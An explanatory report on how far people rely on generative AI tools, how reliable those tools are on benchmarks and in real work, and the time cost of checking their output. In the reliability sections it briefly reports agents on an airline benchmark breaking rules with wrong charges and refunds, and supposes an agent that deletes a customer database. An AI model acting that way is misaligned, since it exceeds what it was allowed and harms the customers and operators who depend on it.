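# Reliance on AI tools, their reliability, and the work of checking their output

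## What do reliance, reliability and the checking burden mean?

Generative AI tools produce text, computer code and images in response to requests in ordinary language. Their output is often right but sometimes wrong, and the mistakes tend to look much like the correct parts. People who act on the output must therefore also find the mistakes before they do damage. Engineers and psychologists studied that task in cockpits, control rooms and factories long before chatbots existed. They asked whether people can come to rely on a machine faster than it becomes reliable, and that question now applies to office work too.

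In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, Karen Feigh (2026), a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes an executive assistant who drafts itineraries and briefings with AI tools. The assistant has caught enough problems in the drafts that she now sets aside time to check them thoroughly. Feigh calls the time and mental energy such checks take the verification burden.

Reliance means acting on a tool's output, with or without checking it. The assistant relies on a draft when she uses it to book a car. Reliability is how consistently, predictably and safely the tool does the task correctly, which differs from its average or best score. The checking burden is the time and attention people spend checking whether output is right and fixing it, per item or in total. The detection rate is the share of errors in checked output that the checker finds. An escaped error is one that passes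 every check and that somebody then acts on, such as a wrong terminal that the traveller discovers at the airport.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) follows safety-critical engineering in dividing reliability into four parts: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning how bad the consequences of failure are. A more capable tool is not automatically better on any of these. Suppose two tools each get 80 of 100 tasks right. If the first fails on the same 20 tasks every time, its users can learn which tasks to check. If the second fails on a different 20 each time, its users have to check every task, so their checking burden is higher even though both tools have the same average score.

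A thought experiment in Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how easily measurements of time saved can miss the checking burden. Two analysts must each write a short brief using figures from three companies' filings, a job that would take an hour and a half by hand. Both get the same AI draft. One checks it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft, leaves it unchecked and finishes in six minutes, saving twenty-eight more minutes but passing on both errors. Someone else may well have to deal with them. *AI Debt* (2026) compares unchecked AI output to a loan whose burden frequently falls on someone other than the borrower. A user's own estimate of time saved can leave that burden out.

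Adoption figures leave out even more, because they show who uses a tool but not what people do with its output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of these, 63% used generative AI at least rarely, at work or in private life. An open question about checking drew 890 usable answers. In 75% of these, people described checking at least sometimes, including 13% who always checked, while 24% described checking rarely or never. One respondent used AI mainly for entertainment and saw no need to verify anything, so this person used AI but hardly relied on it. Another checked at first but grew more trusting over time. An adoption survey would count both people the same way. The answers are self-reported, and habits may have changed since the survey.

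*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a person may also distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance on language models by what people do. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has relied too much on the tool, regardless of how much they trusted it.

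### Relying too much and too little

The standard vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who wrote about automation in general. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it.

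Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. Later research on misuse has concentrated on complacency, which is monitoring a system less than its failure rate warrants, and on automation bias. People show automation bias when they follow a system's wrong recommendation or fail to act because it gave no warning. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping.

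Disuse can be a reasonable response to a badly designed system. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which often arise because designers set an alarm without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose one reading in 1,000 has a fault, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy readings. About ten of every eleven alarms will then be false.

How much reliance is too much depends on the standard. Raees and Papangelis judge case by case: accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. By that measure, a person who accepts everything from a tool that is right 95% of the time over-relies in one case out of twenty. Another standard is whether a person habitually checks as much as the error rate and the stakes justify. Lijo derives a threshold for this by dividing the average time it takes to find an error by the difference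 between the time needed to deal with an escaped error and the time needed for a repair. If the error rate is below that threshold, checking takes more time than it saves. With five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with one that escapes, the threshold is about 0.85%. Someone who stops checking a tool that errs once in a thousand outputs is then making a sound choice, even though an occasional error will get through, but it is hard to know that a tool's error rate is really that low.

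### When does reliance outpace reliability?

Four quantities are enough for a first answer. Let *N* be the number of outputs that people go on to use, *e* the share of them that the tool gets wrong, *c* the share that someone checks, and *d* the detection rate. The tool makes *N* × *e* errors, and checkers catch a fraction *c* × *d* of them, so:

Escaped errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

An office might start with a mediocre tool and careful staff, and later have a much better tool, ten times the output and looser checks.

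| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (*N*) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share wrong (*e*) | 20% | 5% |
| Share checked (*c*) | 90% | 40% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 90% | 60% |
| Errors before checking | 20 | 50 |
| Escaped errors | 3.8 | 38 |
| Escaped errors per 100 outputs | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The tool's error rate fell to a quarter of its original level, but the share of errors that staff missed rose fourfold, from 19% to 76%. These changes cancelled out, so escaped errors rose tenfold, in line with the volume of output. Looser checks were only part of the reason. If the office had kept its old checking standard, 9.5 errors would have escaped, two and a half times the original 3.8. To hold the total at that number, staff would have had to check every output and catch more than 92% of the errors.

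People who warn that reliance is outpacing reliability may mean either that errors per output are rising or that the total number of errors is rising. In this office, the total rose while the rate stayed at 3.8%. The same distinction matters in aviation, where more flights at a constant accident rate mean more accidents. In *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (1992), Weener, then a chief engineer at Boeing, urged the industry to bring the accident rate down as the fleet grew.

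A much stronger claim is that the harm from the errors exceeds the benefit of the added output. The table can't show whether this is true, because it doesn't measure the harm an error does. Lijo's break-even figure allows the comparison by dividing the time saved per task by the extra errors that escape per task. Suppose the office's staff, working by hand, would have let through 0.8 errors per hundred outputs, so that the tool adds three, and suppose the tool saves 18 minutes per output after checking. The break-even figure is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes, so the tool saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to put right.

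The number of outputs cancels out of this calculation. Ten times as many outputs bring ten times the errors and ten times the savings, so a rising total of errors doesn't by itself show that harm has exceeded benefit. It is better evidence if the added outputs are worth less than the early ones, or if many errors at once do more damage than the same errors spread out.

The formula also gives every error the same weight. This is a serious simplification for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions of their own. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most of their failures are benign and some are catastrophic. Thirty-eight misspelt hotel names may matter less than one flight booked for the wrong day. A fuller count would apply the formula to each kind of error separately, multiply each result by the harm that kind of error does, and add up the products. Somebody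 would still have to decide what counts as wrong, because a language model's answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as Ibrahim and colleagues note.

The other large assumption, that checks fall evenly on good and bad output, seldom holds. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered the question on checking said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. This works well if errors look odd, but the researchers warn that it may fail when errors are hard to spot, because nothing then prompts a check. In the later office, 400 checks would leave 23 escaped errors if they reached 45 of the 50 wrong outputs, but 44 if they reached only ten. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, has reviewers start with the items in which the tool states the least confidence. How much this helps depends on whether low confidence goes with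 error.

### Why checking differs from making

A person who writes an itinerary generally knows when it is finished, but Feigh argues that a person checking one has no obvious point at which to stop, because they do not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take. The draft offers few clues, because its good and bad passages sound equally confident. A checker who finds an error has to correct it and check again, while one who finds nothing can feel the effort was wasted, particularly when the tool is usually right.

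Lijo's model quantifies the problem of when to stop checking by treating a check as a search. If an error exists and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of having found it after *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/κ). If κ is five minutes, the checker has a 63% chance of having found the error after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after fifteen. Each additional minute raises the chance by less than the one before, and the chance never reaches 100%.

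On the same curve, staff in the imaginary office need about 11.5 minutes per draft to catch 90% of errors and about 4.6 minutes to catch 60%. They therefore spent about 17 hours on their first 90 checks and later about 31 hours on 400. Checking time per output fell by more than four fifths, but total checking time rose by more than three quarters. Keeping the old standard would have taken about 173 hours. These estimates are optimistic because the curve assumes a checker who would recognise any error given enough time. Feigh observes that the burden grows when a tool helps people produce work they aren't able to evaluate. Extra checking time may help these people little.

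Responsibility complicates the task further. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, analysed a hypothetical computer consultant of the kind that AI developers were then building, which collects data from a user and returns a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its solution. Woods saw this as a double bind between responsibility and authority. Some users will always reject the output, perhaps by finding grounds to call the machine unreliable. Others will leave the decision to the machine, because the consequences of wrongly overruling it would be too serious for them. People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both authority and responsibility, whereas users who defer to the machine remain responsible.

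Woods also suggested modelling the checker as a signal detector, which separates the ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones from the amount of evidence it takes to reject one. A checker who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects all the correct work, so the detection rate means little without the share of correct output that the checker wrongly sends back. Woods considered having the checker solve the problem independently and compare answers, but an office that adopted a tool to save time would then still be doing the work by hand. Present-day chatbots give users more options between acceptance and rejection than Woods's consultant did. Feigh's executive assistant can correct a draft or ask for another, though she remains answerable for the itinerary either way.

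## How fast is reliance on AI tools growing?

Most surveys of AI tools measure how often people use them, so they give only a rough idea of how fast reliance is growing.

The polling company Gallup asks employed Americans how often they use AI in their role, and counts anyone who answers "a few times a year" or more as a user. The share of users rose from 21% in 2023 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) to 53% by August 2026 (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*). The earlier figures in the table come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) and Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, which all use the same Gallup series.

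| Share of employed US adults who use AI at work | August 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 15% | 16% |

Daily use grew fastest, rising by about 60% in a year while the share of people using AI rose by 18%, so existing users are also turning to AI more often. One-point changes between quarters mean little by themselves, since the margin of error was 0.9 points in the first quarter, but the change over the year is too large to be chance. In August 2026, Gallup found daily use at 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries.

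Daily users may still do most of their work without AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, track employed Americans aged 18 to 64 with the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In May 2026, 45.2% said yes, up from 40.7% six months earlier. But Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, notes that generative AI accounts for only 6.3% of all work hours in the same tracker. If users work about as many hours as other people, they spend 14% of their work time using AI, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week.

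Hours spent using AI are an imperfect measure of how much work it does. Someone who spends five minutes instructing an agent and gets back a day's worth of code has used AI for five minutes. As people delegate more, those hours could fall while reliance rises.

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026, found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. A large part of the country's reliance on AI may therefore depend on how a fairly small group of heavy users checks its output.

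### Why business surveys give lower numbers

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. Between 17% and 20% did from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These percentages count every firm equally, whether it has three employees or 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Even the weighted figure probably misses some use, because some employees use chatbots on their own initiative and the survey asks about only two weeks.

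The Census series also has a break in November 2025, when the Census Bureau widened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. In early 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and actual adoption had reached that level by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Recent figures are about double that, less than a year later, but some of the increase is due to the new wording. Growth was fast even under the old question, at 68% for the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

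Firms have recently been good at predicting their own AI adoption. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, described by TechInformed, compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. But in 2023, firms expected adoption to grow much faster than it did.

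In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier and 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. The similar American figure is not directly comparable, because Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms and counts older kinds of AI, such as text analysis.

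### Software as the most advanced case

AI use has spread furthest among software developers. In a large annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of respondents who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026). It was 83% in 2026 (Ardan Labs, *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust*, 2026). The increase from 2025 to 2026 is uncertain because Stack Overflow changed the question from AI tools in the "development process" to AI tools or agents in a person's "role at work". Respondents also choose to take part, so they are not a random sample of developers (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026).

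About four in five developers already use AI, so most of the remaining growth has to come from how much work they hand over to it. Among those who use coding assistants or agents, 73% do so daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), and nearly a third of daily AI users spend four or more hours a day with it. Agents have spread quickly. In the 2025 survey, only 14% of developers used them daily and 38% had no plans to, as The Decoder reported. In 2026, 66% of developers who use AI used coding agents. The 14% figure covers daily use and the 66% figure covers any use, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

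Developers are more cautious about using AI on live systems, where a mistake can reach customers at once. In 2026, 67% used it to write code in areas they already knew and 61% to debug, but only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

Delegation is much rarer in the wider workforce. Kemp reports that 16% of the AI users in Gallup's survey used AI for automation in the second quarter of 2026, which works out to about 8% of all employees. The most common uses were writing and editing (51%) and search or research (49%), where a person usually sees the result before it is used.

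The share of code that AI writes has also risen. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) summarises a survey of 7,258 web developers, who estimated on average that AI generated 56% of their code, up from 28% the year before. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

Anthropic is a poor guide to the rest of the economy. Its engineers know Claude's weaknesses unusually well, can ask the people who trained it for help, and work for a company that gains when customers see Claude doing real work. Code is also easier to check than legal letters, hiring decisions and most other office work, because programmers can compile it and run tests. And the 90% measures how much of the code Claude wrote, regardless of whether anyone checked it. It therefore treats an engineer who reads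 every line before merging it the same as one who merges it unread, although they rely on Claude very differently.

### Has trust risen with use?

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of developers using AI rose by 17 points, while the share who trusted its accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to Tech.co's *Survey*. ADTmag (2026) reported that another 46% actively distrusted it.

The results for 2026 look like a dramatic recovery. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31% the year before. The answer options had changed, however, and the new ones make "some trust" easy to express:

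| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone except those in the fourth and last rows. A developer who would only let AI rename variables counts as trusting it, though the same person might well have ticked "distrust" in 2025. Only 6.6% trust it with important decisions. So the comparison can't show whether trust rose, fell or stayed the same.

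The share of developers with a favourable view of using AI fell from 77% in 2023 to 72% and then 60%, and stood at 62% in 2026. The decline seems to have stopped, although the makeup of the sample may also have changed. Within a single year, heavier users tend to be more positive. In a smaller survey from early 2026, 38% of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47% of weekly users (Stack Overflow, 2026). It is unclear whether practice builds trust or people who distrust the tools use them less.

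People who aren't programmers also worry about reliability. Huang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the views of more than 80,000 people and found that the most common concern was unreliability, including the need to verify AI output. The finding is somewhat more credible because Anthropic had little commercial reason to want it.

People have several reasons to use tools they distrust. One, suggested by the largest group in the Stack Overflow table, is that a tool can save time even if it is often wrong, as long as its mistakes are quick to spot. Many tasks also have low stakes. An awkward sentence in an internal email does almost no harm, and checking the email closely might be more trouble than the error.

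Pressure from employers and competitors also affects adoption. Gallup found that employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week. Gallup treats manager support as the strongest driver of adoption, but causation may partly run the other way, since managers have more reason to encourage AI where it already works well. Among developers, 79% want to improve their AI skills, which Stack Overflow attributes partly to a feeling that those who don't will fall behind. People who feel this pressure may keep using a tool even if they doubt its accuracy, so falling trust won't necessarily slow adoption.

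### How much output goes unchecked?

The best-known figure comes from *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a global University of Melbourne study with funding from the consulting firm KPMG. It found that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure includes people who had skipped a check only now and then, so it is compatible with the survey by Kelley and colleagues, in which 24% described checking rarely or never. Only 13% of those who answered Kelley and colleagues' question said they always checked, so as many as 87% might count as having relied on unchecked output by the Melbourne standard. Neither figure measures the share of outputs that go unchecked, which could be small if most lapses involve trivial tasks.

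Companies that sell related products paid for some of the newer surveys. Sonar, which sells code-review tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and presents verification as the new obstacle to productivity in *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* Glean, which sells workplace AI, published *The Work AI Index 2026* by Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, which has several university co-authors and calls the human work of minding AI "botsitting". Workers in that survey said AI saved them 11 hours a week, while the tracker by Bick and colleagues implies about two hours per user in a 40-hour week. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of worker, and the fivefold gap is a good reason to look at whom a survey asked before using its figures on checking AI output.

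AI companies' own usage data avoid the problem of faulty memory, but they measure something different from surveys. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes its survey measures from those that researchers build from chat logs. A log records what someone asked for, but it usually doesn't show whether that person then compared the answer with the original documents, pasted it into a report or ignored it.

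In 2026, 16% of respondents told Stack Overflow that they visited its site more often to check the source of AI answers, a smaller share than the year before. Developers may be checking less, or they may be checking in other ways, such as following links that the AI tool supplies. In Stack Overflow's smaller survey, only 1% of respondents learned with AI alone, while 58% used it together with technical documentation. Those respondents could have checked the AI's answers against the documentation, but the survey doesn't show whether they did.

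Self-reports probably overstate how much people check AI output. Most people know they are supposed to check, and some will count a quick glance as checking. It is also uncomfortable to admit to using AI output without checking it, so the Melbourne figure may understate how many people have ever done so.

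## How reliable are the tools, and is reliability rising as fast as ability?

Scores for AI tools usually show the share of tasks a model gets right when it tries each one once. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper from a team at Princeton, examined whether reliability had risen along with those scores. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months up to mid-2026.

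The study used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which must browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles an airline's customer service and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each model tried every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made the models' tools fail and changed data formats to see whether the results would change. Twelve metrics cover the four parts of reliability.

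| Part of reliability | What the team measured | Change in recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions in a similar order and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Success after tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models handle failures and new formats well; rewording still causes trouble |
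| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | Calibration clearly better; discrimination better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how much harm this could do | Clearly fewer violations |

Outcome consistency is a demanding measure. For each task, the team took the share of runs that succeeded, *p*, calculated (2*p* − 1)², and averaged the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent solves it in all five runs or fails it in all five, because in both cases users know what to expect. Four successes out of five score only 0.36, and three score 0.04. These scores are slightly generous, since an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each run would still average 0.2 over five runs.

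Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs differ more. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order.

The results for predictability were mixed. An agent has good calibration if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. It has good discrimination if it tends to state higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that gets 80 of 100 tasks right and states 80% confidence every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence can't help anyone choose which tasks to check. When the team asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, recent models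 were much better calibrated than older ones. On GAIA, however, discrimination had not noticeably improved and was worse in some of the newest models.

The team's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The team left safety out of the score because averaging could hide a rare disaster. Agents on τ-bench broke the rules less often than before. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds.

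Some apparent unreliability comes from errors in the tests. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. Models looked better calibrated on those 26 than on all 50, because an agent that is right and confident will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used only two benchmarks, which cover few of the tasks agents do in practice, and tried only one agent design on each. A language model judged the safety violations. They also turned off the random variation that developers can normally adjust, which may have made some agents look more consistent than they are in use. Much newer models have come out since.

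### Would enough ability make reliability redundant?

The paper raises the objection to its whole approach that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Arithmetically, this is partly right. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, 0.64 at 90%, 0.96 at 99%, and 1, or perfect consistency, at 100%.

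But the argument only works when a tool is almost perfectly reliable, and people tend to give better tools harder tasks. An agent may succeed on 99% of last year's tasks but 80% of the ones its users give it now. A high average success rate also doesn't limit the damage from a single failure, since an agent could process 999 refunds correctly and then delete the customer database.

The reliability a tool needs also depends on who acts on its output. The researchers point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their flaws because a person reviews the code. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

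### How often do models slip on easy questions?

Tests of simple tasks show that a model can have a good average score and still be unreliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. They asked every question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would get 16 out of 16 if asked all four questions in a family four times each.

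| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 85.7% | 49.7% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to be correct. A small gap in single-try accuracy can matter a lot to someone who uses a tool repeatedly. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29 points behind when all 16 had to be correct.

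Still, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 tries right in 92.4% of families. Its single-try score was 97.8%, so if every try had the same independent chance of success, it would have done this in only 70% of families. It did better because its mistakes fell mostly on the same few questions each time.

Even when a model repeatedly failed the same questions, its mistakes were hard to learn and avoid, because failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its near-copies. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family of four similar questions, it usually did so on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. A user who saw the model count one set of mugs correctly could not safely assume that it would count the next set correctly.

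People and models also tend to get different kinds of questions wrong. In the human trials, participants did worst on mathematics and logic and best on questions about images, while the models did the reverse. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. A checker who concentrates on what people find hard may therefore overlook the answers that models are more likely to get wrong. The errors can also be easy to miss. One AI judge found that about 40% of the failures it examined were off by one or had a single wrong element, and a second AI judge put the share at 32%.

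These failure rates don't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Most of the models in the final test came out after that selection. People working with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

Reliability on this test has risen quickly from one version to the next. Claude Fable 5.1 would slip at least once in 50% of families and Claude Fable 5.2 in 26%, and the single-try error rate also roughly halved, from 14% to 7%. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the share of families with a slip fell by more than half, from 17% to 8%, while single-try errors fell by less than a third. The OpenAI family figures have margins of error of four to six points, but they suggest that reliability can improve faster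 than average accuracy. This is more encouraging than the Princeton results, although a short question is a much easier test of consistency than a long task with tools.

Some of this reliability comes from reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 tries right in 35% of families at low effort and 68% at maximum effort. For Gemini 4 Carbon, higher effort raised the rate from 55% to 98% on mathematics and similar tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

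### What do time horizons measure?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then have an agent try the same tasks and fit a curve relating its success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, and agents typically finish much faster than people when they succeed.

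The 80% time horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task, and its odds of success halve whenever the length doubles. Its odds would be four to one, an 80% chance, on tasks of just under seven hours. For a 99% chance, the tasks could take no longer than about 16 minutes. Real curves may be steeper or flatter than this, but someone who needs near-certainty always has to use a much shorter horizon than the 50% one.

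METR finds that time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates have grown at very similar speeds, so on software tasks, reliability up to the 80% level has risen about as fast as ability. METR expects similar growth at higher success rates, but it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

Users may still see as many failures as before. If they lengthen the tasks they delegate as fast as the horizon grows, the failure rate stays the same. Someone who always delegates tasks at the 50% horizon will see half of them fail, however good the model becomes. In the earlier formula for escaped errors, a better model lowers the error rate *e* on any given task, but harder tasks can raise it again.

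METR (2026) found that the horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public model had a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR looked at how GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again could help only with the mixed group, and only if someone could tell which attempt had worked.

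The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the human time was an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set.

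Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### What happens when success is harder to check?

Most of METR's tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can score. Its November update added some that need more judgment, and models did less well on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year earlier, METR rated models' test designs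 "clearly below the bar", but it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

One likely reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. It works best when a computer can check the results, as it often can in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in those two fields and warned that it may not extend to others.

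The tools improve fastest on tasks where automatic checks can already catch many mistakes. They may improve more slowly where only a person can judge the result, and each check is likely to take more of that person's time.

### How do the tools perform at real work?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examined tasks that the company's researchers had handed to coding agents, which are closer to ordinary use than a benchmark is. Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human intervention, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) presented the result as a sign that AI development could speed up, but agents still failed or needed help on more than half of these tasks.

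The average covers a wide range of success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A researcher who learned to trust agents from their checks on training runs would trust them far too much with complex inference code.

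The 46% can also make the agents look less useful than they are, because a task that needed one short hint counts against an agent as much as one that a researcher had to redo. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That description assumes human direction, so an agent could meet it and still often need help with a three-hour task.

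### Are benchmark horizons far too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with horizons estimated from data OpenAI and Google have published about their own AI use. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the projections from June to October.

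These ratios depend heavily on the choice of models. The factor of 33 comes from a comparison with matching models on both sides. When Naam instead uses the most advanced models as of 1 September, the projected horizon is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That implies an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes.

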